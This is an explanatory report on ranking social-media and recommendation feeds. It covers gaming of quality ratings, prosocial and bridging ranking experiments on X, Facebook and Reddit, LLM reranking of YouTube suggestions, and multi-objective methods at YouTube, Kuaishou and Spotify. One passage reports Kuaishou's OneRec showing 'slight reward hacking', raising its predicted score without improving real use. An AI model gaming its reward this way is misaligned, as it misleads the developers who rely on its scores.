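Any quality score that affects ranking gives creators a reason to game it. Deng and colleagues tested two simple tricks. They lengthened transcripts by about half without adding meaningful information, and the rating changed for 2% of shallow videos and 5% of those in the middle of the scale. They also gave 50 shallow videos the category labels of deeper ones, and no rating changed. Creators could go much further by using a language model to rewrite a script so that it mentions causes, evidence and counterexamples but adds nothing of value. The researchers did not report testing scripts written to exploit the rating model.

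Random surveys are harder to manipulate directly than likes or reports, because a creator's supporters cannot choose when they will be asked. Supporters can like or report a post at any time, and Cunningham and colleagues describe users who report content to help their own account or cause.

Models that predict survey answers partly reopen this route. If a model has learned that people usually value posts with many likes, a creator can raise a post's predicted survey score by using tricks to get likes. New survey answers may eventually correct the model, but so few people answer that a misleading post could reach a large audience first.

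## Can a feed be ranked for the good of society, and at what cost?

Surveys and quality ratings measure how well a post serves the person who sees it, but some posts harm other people. A user may enjoy a post that mocks the other party's voters, rate it highly, and come away more hostile towards those voters. Researchers have therefore tried ranking posts by their likely effect on relations between groups. The main experiments aim to reduce affective polarisation, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the other.

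### Turning a social aim into a score

A ranking system can't use an aim such as "protect democracy" until someone turns it into a number for each post. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, did this for X, in an experiment that *Science* published in 2025. They started from eight attitudes that earlier research had identified as threats to democracy:

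- hostility towards the other party
- support for undemocratic practices
- support for undemocratic candidates
- support for partisan violence
- opposition to cooperation between the parties
- distrust of other people
- a wish to keep one's distance from the other side
- biased judgement of political facts

A language model then counted how many of the eight each political post expressed. If a post expressed at least four, a browser extension moved it down the feed before the user saw it. About one post in ten in participants' ordinary feeds met that threshold.

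A post's position in a feed strongly affects whether people read it. In *The Ranking Effect* (Chan, Saha and colleagues, 2025), 585 people chose posts to read from screenshots of Reddit's popular feed. The researchers rotated the same ten posts through different positions. A post's odds of being chosen were about 40% lower in positions six to ten than at the top, though participants rarely named position as a reason for their choice. Position did not change how relevant, trustworthy or well made they thought a post was.

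Demotion needs a definition only of what should sink. Bridging-based ranking also defines what should rise. One version favours posts that people on opposing sides both value, a principle that X uses in Community Notes, its system for adding context to posts. Suppose a language model predicts how an average Democrat and an average Republican would each rate a post from 1 to 5. Then

bridging score = the lower of the two ratings

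A post that Democrats rate 5 and Republicans rate 1 has the same average rating as one that both rate 3. But the first post's bridging score is only 1, so it ranks below the second.

The other version looks for qualities in the text, such as curiosity or compassion, whatever side the author is on. People rate a sample of comments for each quality, and a classifier is trained to predict their ratings, but it may learn something else. One classifier meant to detect nuance mostly detected long comments, so Stray and colleagues dropped it from their experiment.

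### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

That experiment, the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, tested both versions of bridging and two other approaches. It covered 9,386 people in the United States who used Facebook, Reddit or X, and ran from September 2024 to February 2025, before and after the presidential election. A browser extension sent the top of each person's feed, usually about 50 items, to the researchers' server, which could reorder, remove or add posts. The researchers randomly assigned each person to an unchanged feed or to one of five algorithms:

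- Uprank Bridging reordered posts and comments by the average of six qualities: reasoning, personal stories, affinity, compassion, respect and curiosity.
- Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic used the same six qualities but subtracted points for negative ones, such as insults, fearmongering and moral outrage.
- Challenging Stereotypes replaced the most political fifth of posts with ones that defied expectations of a party, such as a report that Texas produces more solar power than California.
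- Diverse Approval replaced posts on political and social issues with ones that a language model predicted both parties' supporters would find valuable, interesting and engaging.
- Add News inserted posts from 95 reliable news outlets across the political spectrum, matched to topics in the person's feed. They made up at most 15% of the posts.

Google's Jigsaw unit built the classifiers for the first two algorithms and partly funded those tests. The other three algorithms came from a competition judged by academics.

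The second algorithm's formula was

score = bridging − ½ × manipulation − ½ × toxicity

where each term is an average of several classifiers' outputs, and "manipulation" covers fearmongering, stereotyping, scapegoating, outrage and alienation. Take an invented post that scores 0.6 for bridging, 0.5 for manipulation and 0.2 for toxicity, and another that scores 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1. Uprank Bridging puts the first post ahead, by 0.6 to 0.5. With the penalties, the second wins by 0.40 to 0.25.

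The table gives effects on polarisation and people's reported experiences in standard deviations, and effects on use in minutes a day. An asterisk marks results significant at the 5% level.

| Algorithm | Polarisation | Reported experiences | Facebook | Reddit | X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | −0.19 | +0.15 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042* | −0.016 | −0.37* | −0.22* | +0.48* |
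| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | −0.46* | −0.14 | +0.36* |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | +0.01 | −0.51* |
| Add News | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.38* | −0.04 | +0.19 |
| All five, as reported | −0.027* | −0.038* | −0.37* | −0.20* | +0.32* |

### How much did polarisation fall?

The polarisation index combined how warmly people felt towards each party's voters, on a scale from 0 to 100, with how comfortable they were having friends from each party. Across all five algorithms, the index fell by 0.027 standard deviations, with a 95% range of roughly 0.004 to 0.05. The gap between people's warmth ratings of the two parties averaged about 40 points and narrowed by about 1.5, although that change was not significant on its own.

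Stray and colleagues note that the gap has grown by about 0.6 points a year in the United States, so the change reverses about two and a half years of growth. That comparison makes a small effect sound large, and the team's own summary, *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, calls it small. About half of the change seems to have come from people feeling cooler towards their own party, which may please someone who wants less partisanship but doesn't mean that people think better of their opponents.

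The pooled result is also weak evidence about bridging in particular. On average, five quite different changes reduced polarisation, and one of the two with a significant individual effect was adding news. The two Jigsaw algorithms together reduced polarisation by 0.029 standard deviations, which was not significant at the 5% level. Diverse Approval, which most directly favoured posts that both sides would value, had the smallest estimated effect. The idea may be weak, or the language model may have predicted approval badly. The researchers did not systematically validate its ratings. Most of the differences between algorithms are small enough to be due to chance.

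### What the changes cost

The paper's title describes reducing polarisation "without sacrificing engagement". The reported changes in daily use were 22 seconds less on Facebook, 12 seconds less on Reddit and 19 seconds more on X, or roughly 7% to 11% of participants' average desktop use of each platform. Total use across the three fell by about 11 seconds, which was not significant at the 5% level.

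These headline figures may describe only the Jigsaw algorithms. The results for all five algorithms match those for the two Jigsaw algorithms combined almost to the last decimal place, even though the other three had different effects. A simple average of the five gives −0.29 minutes for Facebook, −0.12 for Reddit and +0.13 for X. Diverse Approval cut time on X by half a minute a day, about a sixth, so ranking for a social aim can certainly reduce how much people use a platform.

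The extra time on X under the other algorithms still suggests that X's own ranking had not maximised time spent, since outsiders raised it by reordering posts for other reasons. But the extension changed all three sites at once, so some people may have moved to X because Facebook had become less absorbing. The extension also couldn't record time spent on phones.

Users also reported worse experiences overall, mainly because of Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. The researchers had asked whether people had recently learned something useful, felt a meaningful connection with others, been negatively affected by something they saw, or seen content they considered bad for the world. To explain these results, Stray and colleagues suggest that news can be upsetting, that people may dislike having their expectations contradicted, and that posts from strangers may have displaced ones people valued.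 Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic reduced polarisation almost as much as Add News without significantly worsening users' experiences, so it looks the most promising of the five.

The experiment found no significant overall effect on well-being, empathy for the other party, support for partisan violence, or beliefs about how much the other side supports violence. Even Add News did not improve people's knowledge of the news. Short surveys in the feed did not detect any effects either, though few people answered them. However, general trust in other people rose by 1.7 points out of 100.

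Only 3,739 of the 17,095 people who installed the extension answered the final survey in January 2025. Drop-out rates were similar with and without the new algorithms, so drop-out probably did not cause the effect. But people who keep a research extension for months may not respond to the algorithms as others would. The sample also leaned Democratic and included only people who did at least 30% of their social media browsing on a computer.

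Stray and colleagues expect larger effects if a platform adopted such a ranking, because it would reach phones, where most use happens, and give creators a reason to write more constructively. Creators might also learn to imitate whatever the classifiers reward. This experiment, like others on a few thousand users, could not test how creators would respond.

### Ten days on X

Piccardi and colleagues ran two shorter experiments in parallel in July and August 2024, which a total of 1,256 Democrats and Republicans completed. After three days with their normal feeds, some participants in the first experiment spent a week with hostile political posts moved down. In the second, some had extra hostile posts from other participants' feeds moved up. Each experiment had its own control group.

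| | Hostile posts moved down | Hostile posts moved up |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure to hostile posts | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth towards the other party, day after the experiment | +2.1 points | −2.5 points |
| Warmth towards the other party, asked in the feed | +3.2 points | −2.6 points |
| Anger, asked in the feed | −5.1 points | +5.1 points |
| Sadness, asked in the feed | −3.7 points | +4.4 points |

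All the scales run from 0 to 100, and all the changes in feelings are statistically significant. The two experiments had opposite results, which is good evidence that the posts caused the changes. However, the estimated effects on warmth are imprecise, with a 95% range of 0.15 to 4.1 for the 2.1-point gain. The effects on anger and sadness had disappeared by the final survey, and the researchers did not test whether the change in warmth lasted beyond the following day.

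The 2024 version of the paper found no significant effect on visits, time spent, likes or reposts. The rate of likes was 4.15% among people with less hostile feeds and 4.96% in their control group, a difference that chance could explain. Piccardi and colleagues say that a larger study might detect an effect on engagement, though probably a small one. A platform should therefore not assume that the change would leave engagement unchanged.

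Stray and colleagues present their 1.5-point result as similar to Piccardi and colleagues' 2.1 points, but the two measure different things. Piccardi's figure is the rise in warmth towards the other party alone, while Stray's is the fall in the gap between people's warmth towards the two parties, and part of that fall came from cooler feelings towards their own side. A like-for-like comparison would show a bigger difference between the studies, as one might expect, since Piccardi's experiment removed nearly all the hostile posts from a very political feed and Stray's made milder changes for longer.

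### Why did Meta's experiments find no effect?

The experiments with Meta that left political attitudes unchanged took place on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election. In one of them, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023), researchers reduced how much 23,377 people saw from friends, pages and groups that shared their politics. For three months, these sources supplied 36% of the posts they saw, compared with 54% in the control group. They saw uncivil language less often, but none of eight measures of political attitudes changed detectably.

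This result is consistent with the later ones. Nyhan and colleagues could confidently rule out only effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more, over four times the Challenge's pooled effect. For the gap in warmth measured in the Challenge, 0.12 standard deviations would be about 4 points, so an effect of one or two points could easily have gone unnoticed in the Facebook experiment.

The experiments also differed in what they demoted. Nyhan and colleagues demoted everything from like-minded sources, including family photographs, and the replacements came more from politically neutral sources than from the other side. Piccardi and colleagues demoted only hostile political posts. Their participants also saw more political content. About a third of the posts they saw on X concerned politics or social issues, partly because the researchers excluded people whose feeds had little such content.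 For the median Facebook user in 2020, political posts made up about 7% of the feed.

The Challenge offers a weak hint that the platform matters. When Stray and colleagues left out everyone who had used X at the start, the estimated fall in polarisation was about half as large and no longer significant. But leaving out only those who used X for more than five minutes a week made no difference.

Meta's involvement is a less convincing explanation. The company helped to run the studies, but it did not pay the academics, who had the final say on the analysis, and it could not block publication. Researchers can test more when they work independently of platforms, though. Daniel Gayo Avello of the University of Oviedo, in a comment for Science Media Centre Spain, praised Piccardi and colleagues for finding a way to alter feeds without a platform's cooperation or approval.

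### What does a language model favour when it reranks?

A platform could ask a language model to reorder the feed for a social aim, without using separate classifiers. Ghasemian, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems*, tested this on YouTube recommendations. They used 9,848 short viewing histories from 97 Americans, each with up to 30 videos that YouTube had suggested next. Three language models reordered the suggestions under two prompts. In one, the models were told only to match the person's history well. In the other, they were also told to include a wider range of topics and views, and less conspiratorial or extreme content.

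The main results cover people with right-leaning histories, because the data contained few left-leaning ones. The table shows the chance that a conspiratorial or extreme video ranked above one that was neither. A 50% chance means the ranking neither promotes nor demotes such videos.

| Model | YouTube's own order | Match with history only | Social aims added |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 48% | 61% | 43% |
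| Qwen3.8 | 48% | 62% | 29% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 48% | 50% | 24% |

The social prompt worked, but it lost much of the improvement in topical match that the simpler prompt had achieved, leaving the match only slightly better than in YouTube's order. It did not produce a detectably wider range of political views than YouTube's order, even though its instructions included this. The study measures what people would have seen, but not how they would have reacted, because no one watched the reordered lists.

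In real histories, topic and party usually go together, so it is hard to tell which one a model is matching. Ghasemian and colleagues separated the two with artificial histories. For example, if a history consisted entirely of strongly conservative videos about abortion, the candidates were liberal videos about abortion and conservative videos about other subjects.

For abortion and immigration, the models favoured videos that matched the topic of the history, even though this meant promoting the opposing side. For elections, they tended to favour videos that matched its party. According to the researchers, election videos also discuss the economy, abortion and immigration, so their topic is less distinct and political side becomes the clearer cue. When every candidate was about the same topic, all the models favoured the side that matched the history. None of the prompts mentioned party.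 A platform that asked a model only for relevant videos could therefore get partisan sorting on some subjects but not others, and would have to test each subject to find out.

### Who chooses the values?

A feed that reduces polarisation changes people's political feelings, usually without their noticing. About three quarters of Piccardi and colleagues' participants said the extension had not affected their experience of X. They had agreed to take part in a study, but a platform's ordinary users might never learn that their feeds were being ranked for this purpose.

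Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern University that concerns about censorship led them to reorder posts instead of removing any. People could still find the demoted posts by scrolling far enough. This protects speech better than deletion, but the Reddit experiment shows that a post that drops even a few places loses much of its audience.

Someone also has to decide what deserves demotion. The penalty for moral outrage in Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic could rank an angry report of a real abuse of power below a friendly but trivial post. Stray and colleagues say they want to make conflict constructive, not eliminate it, but detecting outrage with a classifier doesn't establish whether the outrage is justified. People often disagree about such labels too. Two research assistants agreed only moderately on which YouTube videos were conspiratorial or extreme. In the final human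 labels, 38% of the videos that Ghasemian and colleagues' classifier flagged were acceptable.

The goal of reducing affective polarisation is itself open to dispute. Stray and colleagues acknowledge that some scholars find little evidence that such polarisation leads to support for violence or undemocratic practices. Their experiment slightly reduced polarisation but had no detectable effect on support for violence.

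The effects of engagement ranking are not neutral, although its defenders can argue that it avoids all this by giving people more of what they choose, whatever their politics. Milli and colleagues found that the tweets Twitter's algorithm selected made readers feel better about their own side and worse about the other. Gauthier and colleagues found that X's algorithm shifted opinions in a conservative direction. Ghasemian and colleagues call the wording of a reranking prompt a value-laden choice, since a request for relevance alone promoted congenial videos with all three models and extreme ones with two.

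Aiming for a political effect is still different from tolerating one. Piccardi and colleagues used the same classifier to make people warmer or colder towards their opponents, and a company that can do this could also favour a party. One safeguard is to check whether a ranking affects both sides equally. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant difference in effect between Democrats and Republicans, and in the Challenge the estimated fall in polarisation was 0.026 standard deviations for Democrats and 0.032 for everyone else. As well as checking the effects on readers, a platform would need to check whether its rules demote one side's authors more often, and whether any difference reflects what they wrote or a bias in the classifier.

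Letting each user choose the values their feed is ranked by would avoid imposing a single standard. But hostility also affects its targets, who have no say in what other people's feeds promote.

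## How do developers make one system pursue several objectives?

A platform may want its feed to be relevant, civil, open to new creators and profitable. Developers have four main techniques for making one system pursue several objectives.

| Technique | What developers set | What it guarantees | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | How much each predicted signal counts | A fixed rate of exchange between signals | The amount of each outcome can drift when models or content change |
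| Floor (a constraint) | The least they will accept of some outcome | More weight on that outcome when it falls short | The system can miss the floor if its estimates are wrong or suitable items are scarce |
| Quota | How many places each objective gets | A number of candidates | Later stages can discard those candidates |
| Guidance during generation | How strongly a reward model influences each step | The best trade-off between predicted reward and staying close to the original model | It sets no minimum for any outcome, and the reward model may be wrong |

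### How much weight should each behaviour get?

Most feeds use a weighted sum, as in the two-video example. In the model by Milli and colleagues, the best weights for users depend on how closely each behaviour tracks value (its "value-faithfulness") and on the variance of its prediction (its "noise"). The best weights for producers also depend on "strategy-robustness", which is how hard it is for producers to provoke a behaviour artificially. Producers waste effort trying to outdo each other, so they do best when the weights favour behaviours that are hard to provoke. They waste little effort when predictions are very noisy, because luck mostly decides the ranking, or when predictions are very precise, because a little extra effort rarely changes who wins. The best weights for users and for producers can therefore differ widely.

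The researchers tested their formula with a dataset of about 70 million links shared on Facebook. They had no survey answers, so they treated the "love" reaction as a sign of value and measured the value-faithfulness of the other five reactions by their correlation with it. Each month's data from 2017 supplied weights for ranking the next month's most viewed links, in the same order for everyone. The test compared three sets of weights:

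- value-faithfulness divided by noise, which put the most weight on "love" and "wow"
- value-faithfulness alone, which put the most weight on "love" and "like"
- Facebook's own weights at the time, which heavily favoured the emoji reactions over likes

The weights that allowed for noise produced the most user value. They also selected less content that fact-checkers judged to be misinformation, and the links they selected came from higher-quality websites.

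The result for user value is partly circular, because the researchers calculated value from the same reactions and correlations. It shows that allowing for noise helps to predict their index, but not that people were better off. The results for misinformation and quality are stronger evidence because they rest on outside ratings. But the test used existing links, so it could not show how publishers would respond to the weights. A heavy weight on "wow" might encourage them to write more shocking headlines.

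### Trade-offs that weights cannot reach

Adjusting the weights can't produce every reasonable compromise. Suppose setting A scores 10 for relevance and 0 for variety, setting B scores 0 for relevance and 10 for variety, and setting C scores 4 on both. C is a reasonable compromise because neither A nor B beats it on both measures. But if the two weights add up to 1, C's weighted total is always 4, while the better of A and B always totals at least 5, so no choice of weights selects C. If C had scored 6 on both, equal weights would have selected it.

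*Pareto Multi-Task Learning* (2019) describes this as a general limit of weighted sums. The Pareto front is the set of outcomes where one objective can improve only if another gets worse. Weighted sums can't reach the parts of the front that curve inwards, as it does at C. A platform that cared only about averages could use A half the time and B the other half, averaging 5 on each objective, but no single list would be balanced.

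The same issue arises when developers train one model on a weighted sum of its errors at several tasks. *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (2023) proves that even simple two-layer linear networks can have optimal trade-offs that no choice of weights reaches. In convex problems, weights can reach every optimal trade-off, and *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* (2022) notes that no algorithm can beat well-chosen weights there. The usual difficulty in such problems is finding those weights.

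### Setting a floor

A fixed weight does not guarantee a fixed result. If engineers add a feature to a model, its predictions change, and an objective can lose ground although nobody touched its weight. YouTube's solution, which Chang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ACT*, describe, is to set a floor for each secondary metric and let software find the smallest weights that meet all the floors:

minimise Σᵢ wᵢ² subject to Sᵢ(w) ≥ floorᵢ for every metric i

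Here Sᵢ(w) is the estimated level of metric i under the weights w. To estimate it, YouTube shows random pairs of candidate videos in prominent positions on a small fraction of requests. For each possible set of weights, the software works out which video in each pair would have scored higher, then averages the metric, such as the rate of likes, over those winners. It repeats the search regularly, for example daily. A metric that already meets its floor gets a weight of zero.

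In a live test, the engineers deliberately changed the ranking model in a way that lowered one secondary metric. The metric fell by 13.40% with a fixed weight and by 2.25% with the automatic weights. Routine retraining typically moves this metric by about 0.8%. The floor depends on the offline estimates, which had a correlation of 0.82 with the real changes in 100 past A/B tests.

### Item codes and OneRec

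Weights and floors of this kind apply to a list of items the system has already retrieved. A generative recommender produces its recommendations directly, so developers have to build their objectives into its training or the way it generates. The *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) describes such a system at Kuaishou.

OneRec first gives every video a three-part code. A neural network summarises the video's caption, speech, on-screen text and images, along with information about which videos appeal to the same people. Software sorts these summaries into 8,192 groups, and the group's number becomes the first part of the code. It then sorts whatever the first grouping failed to capture into another 8,192 groups to get the second part, and repeats this step for the third. The parts run from coarse to fine, so two cooking videos might share the first part and differ in the third.

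To recommend a video, the model reads the user's history and predicts the first code, then the second given the first, then the third. If it gives a video's three codes probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.5, the video's overall probability is 0.05. Training on videos that the platform has shown before reduces

loss = −Σⱼ log P(codeⱼ | user's history, earlier codes)

A model that learns only from this copies the choices of the older recommender that selected those videos. OneRec therefore also generates groups of videos for a sample of users, scores them, and makes those that beat their group's average more likely. The scores come from three kinds of reward:

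- The preference reward comes from a network that predicts clicks, likes, comments, viewing and other responses, and combines them into one score for each user. Developers still choose how much each response counts when they train this network.
- The format reward favours codes that belong to a real video.
- Industrial rewards serve other needs of the company, such as limiting low-quality content.

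The format reward was essential. Training on preferences lowered the probability of poorly rated videos, but it also made many valid codes as unlikely as invalid ones, so more than half of the generated sequences matched no video. After the engineers began rewarding valid sequences from a random sample, 95% of generated sequences were valid.

Kuaishou used an industrial reward to limit "viral content farms", accounts that mostly post clipped and repurposed videos. Without a filter, OneRec showed many more of their videos than the old system had. The engineers set a maximum share for these videos and reduced their reward whenever they exceeded it. The farms' exposure fell by 9.59%, while watch time and time in the app stayed stable.

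The choice of reward also affected how people used the app. With 128 videos generated per request, rewarding only predicted viewing raised time in the app by 0.38% but cut the number of videos people viewed by 2.65%. The combined preference reward raised time in the app by 0.26% and the number of videos viewed by 0.17% on the main app.

In another comparison, OneRec learned from its own latest outputs instead of those of a fixed earlier version. Its predicted viewing score rose by a further 5.61%, but time in the app rose by only 0.04%. Kuaishou's engineers attributed this to a poorly defined reward and "slight reward hacking", in which a system raises its score without improving what the score is meant to measure.

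Training rewards alone did not balance the objectives. On its own, OneRec matched the old recommender on time spent in the main app, but likes, follows and comments fell by 1.6% to 2.9%. When the engineers also used the reward model to select among the generated videos, these three measures rose by 2.4% to 5.3%.

### A quota for each objective

OneRec has a single decoder, the part of the network that produces codes, so training it for one objective also changes how it serves the others. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2027), in *Multi-Decoder OneRec*, describe a version that keeps the objectives apart:

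1. A shared base reads the user's history and learns from everything the platform shows.
2. Each objective has an adapter, a small set of extra parameters that modifies the base. In the layers it changes, the weights become W + BA, where W belongs to the base and B and A are narrow matrices with few entries.
3. During training, the software blocks each objective's gradients (the corrections that training makes to a model's parameters) from reaching the base or the other adapters. Learning what people share therefore can't disturb what the watch-time adapter has learned.
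4. Each decoder fills a fixed quota of the candidate list and can't pick a video that an earlier decoder has taken.

In offline tests, the list had 512 places: 86 for videos the user was likely to watch for a long time, 85 for likes, 85 for total watch time and 256 for the general decoder. Without the rule against duplicates, the decoders chose so many of the same videos that the list had only about 208 different ones.

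The watch-time adapter learns from how long a person watched compared with their recent history, so a heavy viewer's usual watch time isn't treated as strong interest. For someone who averages 20 seconds with a standard deviation of 10, watching for 35 seconds counts as +1.5.

Kuaishou tested the system for seven days on Kwai, its app in Brazil, with decoders for watch time, shares and "cold start" (finding an audience for new videos). The table compares the videos each decoder supplied.

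| Decoder | New videos | Share rate | Average watch time, relative to general decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 20.8% | 0.46% | – |
| Shares | 1.1% | 0.77% | −47% |
| Cold start | 95.5% | 0.26% | −54% |
| Watch time | 19.6% | 0.31% | +17% |

Each decoder worked as its developers intended, but often did worse on other objectives. People watched the videos from the share decoder for about half as long as those from the general one.

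The effects on the whole app were much smaller. Usage time per device rose by 0.37%, the number of users still returning after seven days by 0.19%, the number of devices that shared anything by 0.19%, and the cold-start measure by 2.09%. One reason is that the quotas cover only candidates, and the same ranking stages as before then decided what people saw. The generative system supplied 57% of the videos shown.

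The experiment shows that developers can direct a generative recommender towards business goals, several of which are forms of engagement. It did not measure whether people were more satisfied. It also compared the old system with the new one at only one set of quotas, so it doesn't show how raising a particular quota would change the feed. Developers could in principle add a decoder for satisfaction, but its adapter would need enough examples to learn from, and Kuaishou's survey supplies very few. Adding decoders also increases computation. In the offline set-up, four decoders needed 2.23 times as much per session as one.

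### Guiding each step of generation

A new objective in Multi-Decoder OneRec needs a new adapter. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Guided Decoding for Generative Recommendation*, leave the generator as it is and train a small reward model to influence its choices while it generates. At each step, the generator gives every possible next code j a probability P(j), and the reward model gives it a reward R(j). The method looks for new probabilities Q that maximise

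expected reward under Q − β × (divergence of Q from P)

The divergence measures how far the new probabilities are from the generator's own, and β sets how much that counts against them. The solution is

Q(j) ∝ P(j) × exp(R(j)/β)

so the system can simply rank codes by log P(j) + R(j)/β. The reward is the log-odds of the response that developers want. If r is the predicted probability of a click, then R = log(r/(1 − r)).

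For example, suppose code A has a generation probability of 0.30 and a predicted click probability of 0.05, and code B has 0.20 and 0.10. With β = 4, A scores −1.94 and B −2.16, so A stays ahead. With β = 1, A scores −4.15 and B −3.81, so B moves ahead. The order changes when β drops below about 1.84.

The guidance has to act during generation because the system keeps only the highest-scoring partial sequences after each code. If the system drops a video's first code, later reranking cannot bring the video back.

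The researchers tried different rewards on data from Kuaishou's live-streaming service, where viewers can buy gifts for streamers. The table shows how each reward changed the predicted rate of four responses.

| Reward used | Clicks | Long views | Follows | Gifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks | +3.23% | +2.93% | +1.13% | +1.29% |
| Long views | +2.58% | +4.51% | +1.31% | +0.64% |
| Follows | +0.43% | +1.71% | +2.79% | +2.56% |
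| Gifts | −0.62% | −0.10% | +1.65% | +5.66% |
| All four combined | +0.86% | +0.24% | +0.75% | +4.52% |

Every reward had the largest effect on its own target, but each also affected other targets. Guidance towards follows raised predicted gifts almost as much as it raised follows, and guidance towards gifts slightly lowered predicted clicks.

In a two-week live test, Yang and colleagues used clicks as the reward because they are far more common than follows or gifts and therefore easier to predict. The click-through rate rose by 0.392% and watch time by 0.689%. Developers can switch the method to another objective without retraining the generator, but they must still train a reward model for that objective. This is harder for rarer responses, which provide less data.

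### A floor during generation

The setting β controls how strongly the reward counts, but not how much of anything the user gets. Moor, Kretschman and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Primal-Dual Decoding for Multiobjective Generative Recommender Systems*, combine guidance with a floor. Their system at Spotify builds a playlist one track at a time and scores each candidate as

relevance + λ × contribution to the floor

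It starts with λ = 1 and updates it after every track:

λ = exp(−η × (contribution so far − contribution needed to be on pace))

Suppose a playlist of ten tracks must include at least three from a chosen group, and η = 1. The system must average 0.3 of a group track per place to stay on pace, or 0.6 after two places. If neither of the first two tracks is from the group, λ rises to exp(0.6), or about 1.8. If one of them is, λ falls to exp(−0.4), or about 0.67, and relevance counts for more.

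The researchers prove an upper limit on how far a playlist can fall short of the floor. A larger η lowers this limit but can reduce relevance more. The proof assumes that the floor is achievable and that each track the system picks changes the relevance of the others only by random amounts. Real playlists may not meet the second assumption, since one jazz track can make every other jazz track more suitable.

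In a Spotify test on about a million users, the method raised the chosen group's share of streams by 5.44% compared with a system that considered only relevance, while a fixed weight raised it by 3.60%. Total minutes played did not fall. The paper says the gain came "at zero cost to user satisfaction", but compared with the relevance-only system, skips rose by 0.16% with the method and by 0.42% with a fixed weight. Spotify did not disclose what the chosen group was, so outsiders can't judge whether the objective served listeners, artists or the company.

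### Matching an editor's mix of news

A news publisher may want a certain mix of subjects across all its readers, while still giving each reader the most relevant articles on each subject. Kruse, Shimizu and colleagues (2026), in *Normative Alignment of Recommender Systems via Internal Label Shift*, do this by adjusting the output of an existing recommender. If every article i belongs to one category c, then for each user u

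new probability(i | u) ∝ old probability(i | u) × target share(c) / current share(c)

A category's current share is the fraction of the recommender's total probability, across all readers, that goes to articles in that category. Suppose crime has 30% and opinion has 1%, and the editor wants 18% and 3%. The method multiplies the probability of every crime article by 0.6 and of every opinion article by 3. If a reader has a 0.10 chance of choosing one crime story and a 0.04 chance of choosing one opinion piece, these become 0.06 and 0.12 before rescaling, so the opinion piece now appears first. The order of articles within each category stays the same. A dial λ, unrelated to Spotify's, mixes the old and new probabilities, from all old at 0 to all new at 1.

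The correction is only approximate, because the method holds the mix of readers fixed, while in theory changing the mix of categories would also change the mix of readers. A top-ten list can also have a different mix of categories from the probabilities used to produce it.

The researchers used data from the Danish newspaper *Ekstra Bladet* to compare the method with CaliRec, an older technique that builds each list one article at a time and checks the mix as it goes. The table shows how far the average reader's top ten was from the target, where 0 is a perfect match.

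| Target mix | No adjustment | Label shift, best setting | CaliRec, best setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editors' mix | 3.80 | 3.42 | 0.50 |
| Equal shares | 4.87 | 3.16 | 0.03 |

CaliRec matched the target far more closely for individual readers. The label-shift method is designed to match the target mix across all readers. On that measure, it came closer than CaliRec when the target was the editors' mix, but not when the target was equal shares. It also needs less computation. Moving towards the editors' mix slightly improved predictions of what people would read, while moving towards equal shares generally made them worse.

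These were tests on past data, so they can't show how readers would respond. The "editors' mix" was the mix of articles available to recommend, which may differ from what editors think people should read.

### What can developers dial precisely?

Developers can most precisely control what they can count and label. For example, they can reserve exactly 85 places for one decoder, and CaliRec can match equal shares of news categories almost perfectly.

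Adjusting the strength of an objective has less predictable effects. When the target was equal shares, raising the label-shift setting from 0 to 0.3 brought readers' top-ten lists closer to the target, but raising it further moved them away again. When Wang and colleagues gave the watch-time decoder more places in the list in offline tests, the list captured 0.31% more of what people spent time watching. Giving the like decoder more places improved the measure for likes by only 0.02%.

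Researchers are developing controls that adjust more smoothly. *RecSoup* (2026) merges models to offer a range of trade-offs between accuracy, diversity and fairness. In one of its tests on film ratings, a rival method produced only one trade-off, so adjusting its control had no useful effect. *Controllable Generative Recommendation via Guided Token Refinement* (2026) proposes adjustable signals for a recommender that revises unreliable codes as it generates. *ParetoSlider* (2026) trains an image generator to balance several rewards using weights that the user can change without retraining the model.

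None of these settings directly controls whether people are glad of what they saw, because the system can only predict that. If developers set a minimum for predicted satisfaction, the prediction could hold steady while actual satisfaction fell, and they would find out only by continuing to ask people.

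## Can interpretability reveal and adjust what a recommender has learned?

Weights, floors and quotas act on a recommender's training or its output. Developers could also look inside a trained model for what it has learned about people and content, and edit that directly. If a feed's model had learned which users respond to outrage, engineers might find that information and reduce its influence without retraining the model.

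### Why the numbers are hard to read

A recommender represents each user as a list of numbers called an embedding. A model can learn more tastes than the list has numbers. It then stores each taste as a pattern across many numbers, and the patterns overlap. Researchers call this superposition, and it makes embeddings hard to read because each number doesn't stand for a single taste.

Suppose a model uses two numbers to represent three tastes. A taste for horror adds (1, 0), one for westerns adds (0, 1) and one for children's films adds (−0.7, −0.7). Someone who likes horror and children's films equally has the embedding (0.3, −0.7). If we read the first number as interest in horror, this person seems only slightly interested in it. Software can still recover the tastes if each person has only a few. Here, equal amounts of horror and children's films are the only positive mixture of two tastes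 that gives (0.3, −0.7).

Kozaczuk, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *User Embeddings are Superpositions of Interpretable Behavioral Modes*, argue that real embeddings have roughly this form:

user's embedding ≈ Σₖ wₖ dₖ

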